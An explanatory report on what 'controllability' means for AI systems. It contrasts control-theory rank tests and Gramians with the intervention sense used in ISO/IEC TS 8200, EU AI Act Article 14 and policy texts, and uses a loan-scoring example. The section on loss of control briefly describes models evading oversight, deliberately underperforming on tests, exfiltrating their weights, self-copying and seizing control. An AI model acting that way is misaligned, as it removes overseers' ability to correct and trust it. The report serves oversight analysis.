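# What controllability can mean for learned AI systems under human oversight

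## What control theory means by controllable and observable

Control theory is the branch of engineering and applied mathematics that studies how to steer a changing system, such as an aircraft or a chemical reactor, by choosing its inputs. In control theory, a system is controllable if suitable inputs can bring it from any starting condition to any chosen one in finite time. It is observable if someone who sees only its inputs and outputs can work out its internal condition. Standards, laws and policy papers on artificial intelligence also use the word "controllable", but mostly in a looser sense, meaning that a person can step in to correct the system, override it or switch it off. This report calls the engineering property formal controllability and the looser one intervention controllability.

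An off switch lets a person intervene in a system, but it can only bring the system to one state, "off". When a law or standard requires an AI system to be "controllable", an inspector therefore needs to know what to check. The engineering definition is a sensible starting point because it comes with a test, and it is fairly easy to see what the test leaves out.

Most of the AI systems that such documents cover run on a learned policy, a rule for choosing outputs or actions that comes from training rather than being written by hand. Human oversight means that an overseer (a person, a team or a monitoring tool) watches the system and may intervene in it. The policy acts on software and surroundings that have behavior of their own, so the overseer has to deal with those too. The policy, the software and the surroundings together make up the overseen system, which control engineers would call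 the plant.

### State, input, output and disturbance

The vocabulary comes largely from the engineer Rudolf Kalman, whose 1960 paper *On the General Theory of Control Systems* used "plant" for the physical object under control, with a car, an airplane and a chemical reactor as examples. Inputs are the quantities someone can change, such as the position of the car's accelerator or steering wheel. Outputs are the quantities someone can measure, such as the speedometer reading. The state is the smallest set of numbers that, together with future inputs, is enough to predict the plant's future behavior. For a car on a straight road, the state is its position and velocity, and how it reached them doesn't affect the prediction.

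The theory is simplest for linear systems that move in steps:

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t), y(t) = Cx(t)

Here x is the state, a list of n numbers, u is the input and y is the output. The matrix A describes how the state changes by itself, B how the input changes it, and C which combinations of these numbers the sensors measure. Real systems also have disturbances, influences that the overseer does not choose. Lall's Stanford lecture slides, *Observability and state estimation*, add disturbances as an extra term w(t) in the first equation and sensor error as a term in the second. The classical definitions set both terms to zero.

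The running example is a cart on a frictionless rail, whose state is its position and velocity. The matrix A = [[1,1],[0,1]], written row by row, adds the velocity to the position at each step and leaves the velocity unchanged.

### Which states an input can reach

Suppose the system starts at zero. After one step the state is Bu(0), and after two it is ABu(0) + Bu(1). After t steps it is a sum of the columns of B, AB, and so on up to A^(t−1)B, with the inputs as weights. Every state that some choice of weights produces belongs to the reachable set. More time can enlarge this set, but only up to a point. As Lall, in *Controllability and state transfer*, shows, nothing new appears after n steps, because A^n is itself a combination of the lower powers of A (the Cayley–Hamilton theorem). That gives the rank test. The system can reach every state exactly when the matrix

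[B AB … A^(n−1)B]

has rank n, which means that its columns point in n independent directions. Starting somewhere other than zero changes little. Left alone, the system would drift from x(0) to A^t x(0), and the inputs have to supply only the difference between that and the target.

If the input acts on the cart's velocity, then B = [0;1], a column with 0 on top, and AB = [1;1]. The two columns are independent, so the rank is 2 and the cart is controllable. For example, an input of 10 followed by one of −10 moves the cart from rest at position 0 to rest at position 10. The state goes from (0,0) to (0,10) and then to (10,0).

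Now suppose the input changes only the cart's position, as if someone could move it along the rail without changing its velocity. Then B and AB are both [1;0], so the matrix [B AB] has rank 1. A cart that starts with a velocity of 3 will always have that velocity. The overseer can still intervene at every step, and can even hold the cart in place by moving it back 3 units each time. The system therefore has intervention controllability but not formal controllability.

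Kalman's 1960 paper calls a system controllable if, from every state, some input brings it to zero. Gilbert (1963) quotes a broader wording of Kalman's, in which some input can take the system from any initial state to any desired state. *Controllability and Observability of LTI Systems* (Żak, 2010) shows that the two definitions agree for linear systems that change continuously in time under fixed matrices. For systems that move in steps, they agree when A is invertible, as it is for the cart, but can differ otherwise. Żak gives the case A = [[0,a],[0,0]] with B = [1;0]. With no input, this system reaches zero within two steps from any starting state, so it meets the 1960 definition even though no input can move its second variable away from zero. A requirement that an operator can always halt an AI system resembles this weaker definition, and a system that halts by itself would meet it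 even if none of its controls worked.

### What the outputs reveal

A system is observable if its state can be worked out from its inputs and outputs. If the cart has a position sensor, C = [1 0], and the input stays at zero, the first reading is the starting position and the second is the starting position plus the velocity. Subtracting the first from the second gives the velocity, so the two readings determine the whole state. The general test is again whether a matrix has rank n, this time the matrix formed by stacking C, CA, up to CA^(n−1). For the cart, the rows are [1 0] and [1 1], and the rank is 2.

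With a speedometer in place of the position sensor, C = [0 1] and CA = [0 1], so the rank is 1. The readings determine the velocity but not the position. If two states produce the same readings under every input, "no signal processing of any kind" can separate them, as Lall puts it. Known inputs do not make the state of a linear system harder to determine, because the observer can calculate their effect on the readings and subtract it.

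The two rank tests look alike because of what Kalman called the principle of duality. If we transpose A (flip it over its diagonal) and replace B with the transpose of C, the observability test for the old system becomes the controllability test for the new one. Doing this to the cart with the position sensor, then swapping the names of the two variables, gives the cart with a push on its velocity. A system can still be controllable without being observable. For example, a cart with a push on its velocity and only a speedometer is controllable, but nobody can work out its position from the readings.

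An overseer may care less about the whole state than about the output. A system is output controllable if inputs can bring its output, as opposed to its state, to any chosen value. This is true exactly when the matrix [CB CAB … CA^(n−1)B] has as many independent rows as there are outputs. The cart that someone can only lift and put down is output controllable if the output is its position, even though its velocity can't be controlled. A system with a controllable state can also have outputs that aren't controllable. For example, if two sensors both read position, no input can make their readings differ.

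Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, divides any linear system into four parts, according to whether inputs can change them and whether outputs reveal them. He proves that input–output tests on a system that starts at rest identify only the part that is both controllable and observable. His example is a circuit with a coil and a capacitor whose values are matched. One combination of the stored quantities responds to the applied voltage but does not affect the current, and another affects the current but does not respond to the voltage. If the circuit starts at rest, its current is proportional to the voltage, as in a plain resistor. A system can therefore pass many input–output tests and still have internal parts that the tests did not reveal.

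### Parts that settle without control

Failing the rank test is not always serious. If the cart has friction, so that A = [[1,1],[0,0.5]], its velocity halves at each step. With B = [1;0], the input still moves only the position and the rank is still 1. The overseer cannot change the velocity, but less than a thousandth of it is left after ten steps, and the input can bring the position to any value. Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, call such a system stabilizable, meaning that every part of it the input cannot affect is stable. They show that only then can a feedback rule, which computes each input from the current state, make the whole system settle. The frictionless cart with the same input fails even this weaker test, because its velocity never fades.

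Detectability is the counterpart for observation. It requires that whatever the outputs do not reveal dies out by itself. With A = [[0.5,1],[0,1]] and a sensor that reads only the second variable, the outputs do not reveal the first. But if an observer guesses the first variable's starting value and runs the same equation forward, the error halves at every step, so the estimate becomes accurate whatever the initial guess. The frictionless cart with only a speedometer is not detectable, because the error in a guessed position stays constant.

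These weaker properties may well be more useful for oversight, because hardly anyone needs to steer every internal quantity of an AI system. It matters more whether the quantities that nobody can steer or see will fade or grow.

### The effort behind a yes

The rank shows whether a system is controllable, but not how large the inputs must be. If the push on the frictionless cart is a thousand times weaker, so that B = [0;0.001], the columns B and AB are still independent and the rank is still 2. But moving the cart from rest at 0 to rest at 10 in two steps now takes inputs of 10,000 and −10,000.

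Kalman closed his 1960 paper by asking whether controllability and observability could be numerical quantities and not just properties that a system has or lacks. For linear systems the usual answer is a matrix called the Gramian. For t steps it is

W(t) = BBᵀ + ABBᵀAᵀ + … + A^(t−1)BBᵀ(Aᵀ)^(t−1)

where ᵀ marks the flipped matrix. Measure effort by adding up the squares of the inputs (engineers call the sum energy). The least effort that takes a controllable system from zero to a target x in t steps is then xᵀW(t)⁻¹x. For the cart with B = [0;1] and two steps, W = [[1,1],[1,2]], and the trip to position 10 costs 200, which is 10² + 10². With three steps the best inputs are 5, 0 and −5, and the cost falls to 50. With ten steps it is about 1.2. Lall remarks that it takes less energy to get somewhere "more leisurely". Weakening the push a thousandfold multiplies each of these figures by a million.

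Observability also has a Gramian, which determines how uncertain an estimate of the system's state is. Suppose each reading of the cart's position has a random error with a variance of 1. The best estimate of the velocity then has a variance of 2 after two readings and 0.5 after three. These values equal the minimum control energy needed to move the cart by one unit in two steps and in three, which illustrates the duality between observability and controllability.

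The Gramian depends on the units of the input, however. A weak input and a strong input measured in finer units can have the same B. The Gramian's values are therefore meaningful only alongside a penalty on inputs or a limit on their size, and a limit can make it impossible to steer a system that passes the rank test. Take a single variable that doubles at each step, x(t+1) = 2x(t) + u(t), where u must lie between −1 and 1. This system passes the rank test. From a start of 0.9, the overseer can bring the variable through 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2 to zero. From 1.1, the strongest correction yields 1.2, then 1.4, then 1.8, and the variable never returns to zero. Kalman had already shown that when inputs are limited, a system can be steered to zero only from a bounded range of starting values in the directions that grow without input. Safety engineers therefore look for the recoverable set, which contains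 the states from which some input can still keep the system safe under any allowed disturbance.

### For every start and every target, there exists an input

A system is formally controllable if, for every starting state and every target state, there exists a sequence of inputs that leads from one to the other. Because "for every" comes before "there exists", the sequence may be different for each pair of states. The definition does not include a method for finding it. Lecture notes from Columbia University include this warning right after the tests for controllability: "controllability does not address how to get to a specific state".

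Finding the inputs for the cart takes one line of arithmetic, but only for someone who knows A, B and the starting state. Dahleh and colleagues note that steering by a precomputed plan assumes inputs without limits, an accurate model and an accurately known starting state. If the overseer believes the cart is at rest when it is moving at 0.1, the plan of 10 and then −10 leaves it at 10.2 and still moving, so the error keeps growing.

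Requiring one input sequence to work from every starting state is a much stronger demand than controllability, which allows a different sequence for each state. The frictionless cart cannot meet it, because two carts that start in different states and receive identical inputs never end up in the same state. A single feedback rule does work from every state. If the input is always minus the position minus twice the velocity, the cart comes to rest at zero in two steps. But the rule uses the state at every step, so it also requires observability. An ordinary brake works with one fixed command because the friction adjusts to the motion, which amounts to feedback built into the hardware. An emergency stop for an AI system is also a fixed command, and whether it works from every state depends on what the system does after receiving it.

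A system that can reach a state cannot always stay there. The cart can reach position 10 with a velocity of 5, but one step later it will be at position 15 whatever the input. It can remain only in states with zero velocity. Controllability also does not restrict the path the cart takes to its target. On the two-step trip to position 10, the cart passes through a velocity of 10, and the rank test does not show whether that speed is dangerous.

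The definition also does not distinguish good targets from bad ones. Full rank means that every state, harmful or harmless, can be reached with some input. A careless operator or an intruder with access to the inputs can reach the same states as a responsible overseer, so more formal controllability does not automatically mean more safety.

### Systems that are nonlinear, random or finite

When Kalman presented the 1960 paper, the Soviet control theorist L. I. Rozonoer objected that controllability and observability were precise only for systems of a specific type and lost their clarity in more general use. Kalman conceded that the paper was important only for linear systems and replied that, at his level of generality, basically nothing was known about nonlinear ones. Later work filled part of this gap. *Controllability and observability*, an entry in the mathematics wiki nLab, lists a paper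 by Hermann and Krener as the extension to nonlinear systems. In a nonlinear system, being able to move from one state to another doesn't guarantee being able to return. If x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t)², for example, some input takes the state from 0 to 5, but no input takes it from 5 to 0. Engineers often replace a nonlinear system with a linear approximation around one operating point and apply the rank test to that. The result holds near that point but may fail far from it.

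When a system is random at each step, an input sets only the probabilities of its next state, so requiring it to reach an exact state rarely makes sense. One asks instead whether some input brings the system into a target region with at least a given probability. The answer depends on the region, the probability and the time allowed, all of which someone has to choose.

Other systems have a finite list of possible states and no numbers to add or scale. Rank means nothing there, but the idea of reaching states survives as a matter of routes. Draw each state as a point and each input as an arrow to the state that follows. The system is controllable if a route leads from every point to every other. Kalman noticed in 1963 that E. F. Moore, in early work on abstract machines, had called this property "strongly connected", and that the two men's theorems concerned the same abstract facts. (For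 systems described by sequences of events, control theorists use "controllable" in yet another sense, to do with which events a supervisor is able to block.)

A language model has something of all three. Its network is nonlinear, and it usually picks each piece of text at random from computed probabilities. Those probabilities depend on its fixed weights and the text so far, which is one of a finite but enormous number of possible texts. Nobody can write down an A and a B for such a system, but an inspector can try inputs and record what follows. One input that works proves that the target can be reached from that starting point, but a long search that finds none may only mean that the search was poor.

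## The ISO/IEC specification on controllability of AI systems

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write voluntary technical standards that companies and governments use. In April 2024 they published *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (TS 8200), a specification that applies much of the vocabulary of control theory to AI. It covers the states of an AI system, how a person can observe and change them, and the resources this takes. When ISO/IEC stated the purpose of the project, which started in 2021, they cited deep neural networks as an example of systems whose behavior is uncertain because nobody can fully explain them, and said this may bring hazards that users cannot predict.

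### The definition and its two conditions

TS 8200 defines controllability as the property of an AI system that allows a controller to intervene in the system's functioning, a definition it takes from an earlier ISO/IEC glossary, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022). The controller is an authorized human or "another external agent", so it can be software. That software can use reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, in which case the controller also runs on a learned policy.

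This is intervention controllability, and the definition leaves open what the intervention has to achieve. Two related documents use the idea in similar ways. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 24028, on trustworthy AI, has no definition but describes mechanisms that let an operator take over from the system. ISO/IEC's *Quality model for AI systems* (2023), also known as ISO/IEC 25059, has two terms. User controllability is the degree to which a user can intervene appropriately and "in a timely manner". Intervenability is the degree to which an operator can intervene in time to prevent harm, and the key to it is being able to observe the state and move the system from an unsafe state to a safe one. That makes intervenability the more demanding term, because it includes a destination. (Road-vehicle engineers use "controllability" in yet another sense, for how well people can avert harm when a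 vehicle malfunctions.)

Under TS 8200, an AI system can achieve controllability if it can represent its states to the controller in a way that lets the controller control it, and if it can accept and execute instructions that make it change state. These conditions resemble observability and formal controllability, respectively, but are weaker.

Observability concerns the whole state, whereas the first condition requires only the information the controller needs, and accepts "observable characteristics" in place of internal parameters. The frictionless cart with only a speedometer would meet the condition if the controller's job is to keep its speed below a limit. How much information has to be available therefore depends on the purpose, which somebody has to choose. The condition is stricter than the theory in one practical respect, because the information has to reach the controller in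 a usable form, while a system can be observable even if working out its state takes a month of computation.

Formal controllability requires that, for every pair of starting and target states, some input takes the system from one to the other. The second condition requires only that instructions cause transitions, without specifying how many states they must reach. The definition of a transition includes a change "to the same state", so read literally, an instruction that changes nothing would count. A machine with an off button and a lamp that shows whether it is on meets both conditions, even though no instruction can bring it to any other state once it is off.

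A later clause on target states comes closer to control theory. Target states are a finite set of states that stakeholders find acceptable. Designers should identify them in advance, and the states should be reachable "under certain circumstances". The clause therefore covers only chosen targets and some starting states. But ISO/IEC also count transitions that the system makes by itself or that an outside event forces on it. This leaves the same gap as Kalman's 1960 definition, because a system that halts by itself can meet either one.

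### Control points, handovers and safe states

Most of the other terms describe how a controller gains control of a system, which control theory usually takes for granted. In a bank's AI system that approves or refuses loan applications, for example, the control points are the parts of the interface where someone can apply a control, such as a pause button, a setting for the highest acceptable risk or the power switch. The span of control is the subset of control points that serves a particular purpose. The span for halting approvals immediately might contain the pause button and the power switch but not the risk setting.

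Transfer of control means that the control points pass from one controller to another. When the night supervisor takes over from the day supervisor, the day supervisor releases the control points ("disengagement") and the night supervisor takes them over ("engagement"). Neither has to use the controls for this to happen. Distinguishing the transfer of control from control itself is useful because a pause button can work even when nobody knows who is responsible for pressing it.

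The cost of control includes the time, energy and other resources used, and any effects on the outside world. For the bank, it would include staff hours and the delay for applicants. This is broader than the effort the Gramian measures, but the definition contains no rule for adding hours of work to days of delay.

The specification defines a safe state as one that does not have or lead to "unwanted consequences or loss of control". All other states are unsafe, and uncertain states count as unsafe too, so whoever calls a state safe has to show that it is. As with the recoverable set, whether a state qualifies depends on what can happen next, but it is unclear which inputs the definition assumes. For example, a car moving fast on an empty road avoids harm if the driver steers but crashes if nobody does. If a state is safe only when no input leads to harm, a useful system is almost never in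 a safe state. If it is enough that some input can always avoid harm, whatever the disturbances, the safe states are the recoverable set.

It is also unclear who decides which consequences are unwanted. ISO/IEC give the example of an AI system that blocks a loan because it wrongly predicts that the applicant will not repay. They treat this as a failure to operate as specified, but not one that by itself puts the system in an unsafe state. The bank might agree, but the applicant may well see the refusal as an unwanted consequence.

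An "out of control state" is an unsafe state in which the system cannot listen for or execute instructions. Possible reasons include broken communication, defects, a lack of resources and security problems. The definition covers the instructions a system receives but not the information it sends back to its controller. A system that executes every instruction but shows its controller false readings is therefore not out of control by this definition, even though the false readings may lead the controller to keep sending the wrong instructions.

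### A loan-scoring system with four states

TS 8200 uses "state" more loosely than Kalman did, to mean one of several "stages or phases" of operation. A trained model can have millions of adjustable numbers, and the specification lets designers map the continuous space of their possible values onto a short list of discrete states. The result is a finite state machine, a model with a limited number of states and transitions between them. ISO/IEC recommend that every state mean something for the business and last long enough for tests. Qualified people should be able to observe it, for example through logs, and a defined set of operations should lead into it.

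Following the last two recommendations makes it fairly easy to pass tests of observability and reachability, because the list contains only states that people can observe and put the system into. Control theorists instead define the states first and then test which of them the inputs can reach.

A simple machine for the bank could have four states. In "running", the model decides applications by itself. In "paused", applications wait in a queue. In "manual", staff decide them, and in "off", the software is shut down. The table shows the state each command leads to, and a dash means the command has no effect.

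| Current state | Pause | Resume | Take over | Shut down | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running | paused | – | manual | off | – |
| Paused | – | running | manual | off | – |
| Manual | paused | – | – | off | – |
| Off | – | – | – | – | paused |

A reachability test covers 12 pairs of starting and target states. Nine pairs need one command, and the other three (off to running, off to manual, and manual to running) need two. The machine is therefore strongly connected, and so formally controllable.

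If we remove the start command, no route leads out of "off" and only nine pairs remain. The system is no longer formally controllable, but the bank can still stop it at any time. Many overseers would accept that, or even prefer it for a system that should stay off until someone has inspected it.

The shut-down command also leaves the system in the "off" state whatever state it started in, so the operator doesn't need to know the current state. No fixed sequence of inputs could bring the frictionless cart to the same state from every starting state.

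Observation is easy if a screen displays the state. If the operator can see only whether automated decisions are coming out, their presence shows that the system is running, but their absence could mean any of the other three states. The operator then has to send commands to find out which. If "resume" starts the decisions, the system was paused. If it doesn't, the operator sends "start" followed by "resume". If decisions then begin, the system was off, and if they don't, it was in manual. This method may restart a system that someone had switched off for a good reason.

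### What "running" covers

The test shows that the bank can switch between four modes, but not which loans the model approves while it is running. If an application consists of ten yes-or-no answers, there are 1,024 possible applications and 2^1024 different rules for approving or refusing them, a number with 309 digits. A model is "running" whichever of these rules it follows, including one that refuses everyone or one that refuses everybody from a particular district. The diagram stays the same if the bank retrains the model overnight and its rule changes.

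A state in Kalman's sense would have to include the model's weights, because nobody can predict the next decision without them. An overseer who sees only the status "running" knows that the model is making decisions but not what they will be. The commands are similarly limited, since "pause" stops unfair refusals only until someone issues "resume".

The bank could divide "running" into two states, one with a refusal rate of up to 40 percent and one with a higher rate. This would make some harmful changes visible, but it would also make the reachability test harder to pass, because none of the five commands reliably leads from the high rate back to the normal one. "Resume" could now lead to either state, depending on the model and on who applies that day. The bank would learn more from failing this test than from passing it on the four-state diagram. Still, adding states only helps with the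 kinds of harm that somebody has already thought of. For example, these two states wouldn't distinguish between models that have the same refusal rate but refuse very different people.

ISO/IEC acknowledge this limit. They want designers to check whether their list of states is complete, but add that nobody can determine all the outputs of a deep learning model in advance, so "unidentified states can always exist". Since uncertain states count as unsafe, this suggests that a deep learning system may always have unsafe states that are missing from its diagram. Designers cannot test a specific response to a state they have not thought of, so the best protection is probably a command that works in any state, like "shut down" in the table.

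Even the "shut down" command is reliable only if the arrow from "running" to "off" holds in every condition that "running" covers. If the software handles commands and applications in a single queue, "shut down" may take effect within a second on a quiet morning but have to wait behind 5,000 applications on a busy one, a delay that a test on the quiet morning would not reveal.

The diagram also leaves out the world outside the software. If the system approves a bad loan and the bank pays it out, "pause" does not recover the money. TS 8200 warns about such side effects, some of which are irreversible. The overseen system includes the borrowers and their accounts, so returning to "paused" restores only a small part of its earlier state.

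### Tests, retraining and missing numbers

ISO/IEC state that transitions to target states should be verified and validated during system testing. Control is effective if it works as intended, has acceptable side effects and uses the correct span of control. ISO sells the full document for 159 Swiss francs and offers the opening clauses, including all the definitions, for free. The free clauses contain no numerical threshold. A transfer of control should ideally stay within "reasonable" limits of time and energy, and a state should last for a "sufficient" time. The tolerance for counting a state as stable also depends on the business. The quality model doesn't put a number on "timely" either. The bank would have to write its own threshold, such as at most five seconds between the pause command and the last automated decision.

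The opening pages are also milder than the original statement of purpose. In that statement, ISO/IEC wrote that the effectiveness of control transfer "needs to be tested" and that its cost determines how effective controllability is. The published introduction says only that people can do this testing and can consider the cost. The change may be partly due to ISO's drafting rules, which keep requirements out of introductions.

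The later clauses include requirements for controllability in general and separate requirements for continuously learning systems, which the glossary describes as systems that keep training while in operation. These clauses also cover levels of controllability, functional and non-functional tests, and "retrospective validation". The annexes contain examples of how to document the results.

Continuous learning is a problem for any test of behavior. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), which reproduces the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, explains that verification becomes less valid as a system's behavior moves away from what was tested. If the bank's model retrains every night, last month's test of its refusals may already be out of date. A test of the pause button should remain valid for longer, provided that the software around the model has not changed.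 The diagram's coarse states describe little about the model, but they have the advantage of remaining accurate after retraining.

Thresholds may come from other documents. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Compendium on Standardization for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists two ISO/IEC projects then under development, one on statistical measures of reliability and one on verification by formal methods, simulation and evaluation. The published standards it lists include the glossary and the quality model, but not TS 8200.

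SIS (2024) in Sweden, BSI (2024) in Britain, CSA in Canada and Standards New Zealand (2025) have adopted TS 8200 under the same title. In Russia, Rosstandart (2023) based a preliminary standard on the committee draft. The Russian standard took effect in January 2024, three months before the international version was published, and expires on January 1, 2027. ISO's catalogue lists the 2024 text as the first edition, with no revision. A technical specification has less standing than a full international standard, and the German standards body DIN lists TS 8200 as a "pre-standard". Unlike the EU's AI Act, TS 8200 creates no legal duties by itself.

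### The case for the loose definition

The loose definition is useful because it works for any architecture. Nobody can apply the rank test to a large neural network, whereas the bank's four-state diagram needs only a list of modes and commands. If the bank replaces its neural network with a decision tree, its contract with the supplier can keep the same commands and the same tests for them. ISO/IEC consider controllability important for systems that are not fully explainable or whose behavior cannot be verified, and formal controllability is hardest to establish for those same systems.

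It would also be odd for a regulator to demand formal controllability of a loan model. A formally controllable model must have, for example, some input that can put it into a state where it refuses everyone from one district. The bank needs to be able to stop the model, take over its work and return it to service, and the four-state diagram covers all three.

The ISO/IEC specification describes controllability as a "technical prerequisite of human oversight". This modest claim seems right. Even well-trained staff cannot oversee a system if they cannot see what mode it is in or if it doesn't execute their instructions. An inspector can find such defects without understanding the model. But meeting this prerequisite does not establish that oversight works. A scorecard with ten written rules and a neural network with billions of weights can have the same four-state diagram, even though staff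 can predict only the scorecard's next decision by reading its rules.

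## Laws and policy documents on keeping AI under human control

The European Union's AI Act requires the AI systems it classes as high-risk to be designed so that people can "effectively" oversee them during use. Its list of high-risk uses includes deciding whether a person is creditworthy, so it would cover the bank's loan model. The oversight requirement is in the current text of *Article 14*, the main provision, as published by the European Commission. The article does not use the word "controllable". The duty falls mainly on the provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. The bank, which uses the system, is the deployer.

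Oversight must aim to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, where technically feasible, or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. The measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and setting.

### The duties in Article 14

Article 14 lists what the provider must enable an overseer to do. The table groups these abilities by whether they mainly concern the outputs the overseer sees, the inputs the overseer can use, or the overseer as a person.

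| The overseer must be able to | Mainly a claim about | What Article 14 leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| understand the system's capacities and limits | the person | how much understanding is enough |
| monitor it and detect anomalies | outputs | how soon, and how many misses are acceptable |
| stay aware of automation bias | the person | whether awareness has to change any decisions |
| interpret the output correctly | outputs and the person | the acceptable rate of misreadings |
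| decline to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | inputs | how long this stays possible, and what reversal has to restore |
| intervene or stop it | inputs | the time limit, and which states are safe |

Nobody can check claims about the overseer by inspecting the software. Article 14 requires only that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically. A loan officer may know about this bias and still approve every recommendation from the model. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), it is still a challenge to define when oversight is effective, when overseers recognize automation bias, and when they understand a system's limits well enough.

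Monitoring resembles observability but has a narrower aim. The overseer has to detect "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance", which requires less than working out the system's whole state but more than seeing that the system is running. Interpretation depends on both the display and the reader. For example, a loan officer who sees 0.62 on the screen has to know whether that is the probability that the applicant will repay or that they won't.

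The override duty covers several different actions. A bank officer who disregards a model's refusal of a loan changes what the bank does with the output, but not the model itself. Reversing a decision is harder because it requires restoring something like the earlier state. The bank can quickly reopen a refused application, but the applicant may already have lost a house to another buyer. Article 14 mentions reversing the system's "output", which on a narrow reading means correcting the record.

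The stop duty comes closest to control theory because it specifies a target state. The overseer must be able to intervene in the system's operation, or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it "to a halt in a safe state". But Article 14 does not define a safe state or limit the time for reaching one. Halting the loan model and leaving applications in a queue is probably safe enough, but immediately halting software that is steering a vehicle could be the most dangerous option. Article 14 also does not require that the system can be restarted, so the bank's state diagram would comply even without the start command. And because the text joins intervening and interrupting with "or", a provider might argue that a setting for the approval threshold is enough. That reading seems strained to me given the duty's purpose, but the wording allows it.

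Article 14's only numerical requirement applies to systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. The deployer may act on a match only after at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, migration, border and asylum work. Suppose each checker wrongly confirms one false match in ten. If their errors are independent, one false match in a hundred gets through. If the second checker always agrees with the first, one in ten still gets through. Article 14 sets no limit on this error rate.

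The guide *EU AI Act human oversight* explains that Article 26(2) gives the deployer a share of the work, making it responsible for the overseers' competence, training, authority and support. The bank could therefore break the law even with a perfect stop button if the only employee on duty has no authority to press it.

### Dates and the draft European standard

None of these duties apply yet. The AI Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, and all its rules were due to apply by August 2, 2027. In July 2026 the EU amended it through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which delayed the rules for high-risk systems without changing the wording of Article 14. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, those rules now apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as the loan model, and from August 2, 2028 to AI inside the regulated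 products covered by Annex I.

One reason for the amendment was that technical standards were late. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Omnibus, states that the delay had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the standards translate legal requirements into technical specifications and help providers demonstrate compliance. The European standards bodies adopted "exceptional" measures to speed up the work, announced in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). They aimed to have the standards available by the end of 2026.

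CEN-CENELEC has finished at least one standard for the EU AI Act. It covers quality management and took effect on October 14, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is at an earlier stage. DIN, the German standards body, released the draft on August 7, 2026, and took public comments until October 7 (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026).

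The draft standard covers several of the gaps in Article 14, according to the table of contents that DIN published. It has clauses on the "reaction timeframe", the transition to a safe state, testing for automation bias, and cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. It also has separate clauses for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output. Because the standard has to apply to every kind of high-risk system, it will more likely tell providers how to choose a time limit than set a single limit.

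### How policy documents describe losing control

Article 14 covers systems with a particular high-risk use. Policy documents on the most capable general-purpose models more often start with the failure to be prevented, which they call "loss of control".

The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which AI companies can sign voluntarily, defines the risk as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". In control terms, shutting a model down requires only one reachable state, whereas directing it requires many. It is unclear whether people have lost control when they lose one of the three abilities or only when they lose all of them. If losing one is enough, a model that people can always switch off but cannot steer is already out of control. The definition also sets no threshold for "reliably", so a stop command that works 99 times in 100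 might or might not count as reliable.

The code also treats a model's ability to evade human oversight as a possible source of risk, and its definition of deception includes a model that detects a test and deliberately underperforms. It therefore covers failures to observe a model as well as failures to command it. The code sets deadlines for companies to report incidents, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including one in which a model copies its own weights out of secure storage, and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Its definition of loss of control includes no deadline for shutting a model down.

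*California SB 53* (2025) includes a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" in its definition of catastrophic risk. The risk must be of materially contributing to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition also covers cyberattacks and acts equivalent to serious crimes that a model carries out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". It specifies how much harm counts but not what "control" or "meaningful" means. The phrase "developer or user" is also puzzling because the two can want different things. For example, a developer's safeguard that makes a model refuse a user's order maintains the developer's control by reducing the user's.

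The law's reporting duties cover smaller events. As the Future of Privacy Forum explains in *California's SB 53*, developers must report loss of control that causes injury or major property damage, and cases in which a model deliberately evades their safeguards. They have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death.

China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee first published in 2024, includes the risk that future AI becomes uncontrollable, acquires resources, copies itself and tries to take control from humans. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, treats loss of control as a condition rather than a single act. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) lists the report among works that describe AI systems as operating outside human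 control.

These differences affect what an inspector would look for. Under the EU code, a failed shutdown test could be evidence of the risk even if nobody was hurt. California's definition of catastrophic risk requires that the model's behavior could lead to a very large harm. A state in which AI operates outside human control might arise without any failed command, if people stopped giving commands. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the evaluation group Apollo Research, discuss the lack of a definition that officials can act on. Chin and colleagues report that Stix and colleagues suggest describing cases by how severe the loss of control is and how long it lasts. This helps rank incidents, but someone still has to decide what control people had in the first place.

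### Meaningful human control

One meaning of control comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, in which campaigners and governments called for "meaningful human control". The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined the phrase in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They built on a theory that people are morally responsible for actions that come from a mechanism that responds to reasons.

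The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of the situation. The tracing condition requires the system's actions to be traceable to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands what the system can do and accepts that others may hold them responsible for its effects.

A system can be under meaningful human control without an operator, because neither condition requires one. Having an operator who approves everything isn't enough to meet them. Suppose the bank refuses loans because some applicants cannot repay. An inspector could submit the same application twice and change only the district. If the decision changes and the district has no bearing on repayment, the model isn't tracking the bank's reason, even if its pause button works. The tracing condition fails if the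 developers assumed that the bank would check for such effects, the bank assumed that the developers had, and nobody understood the model well enough to answer for it.

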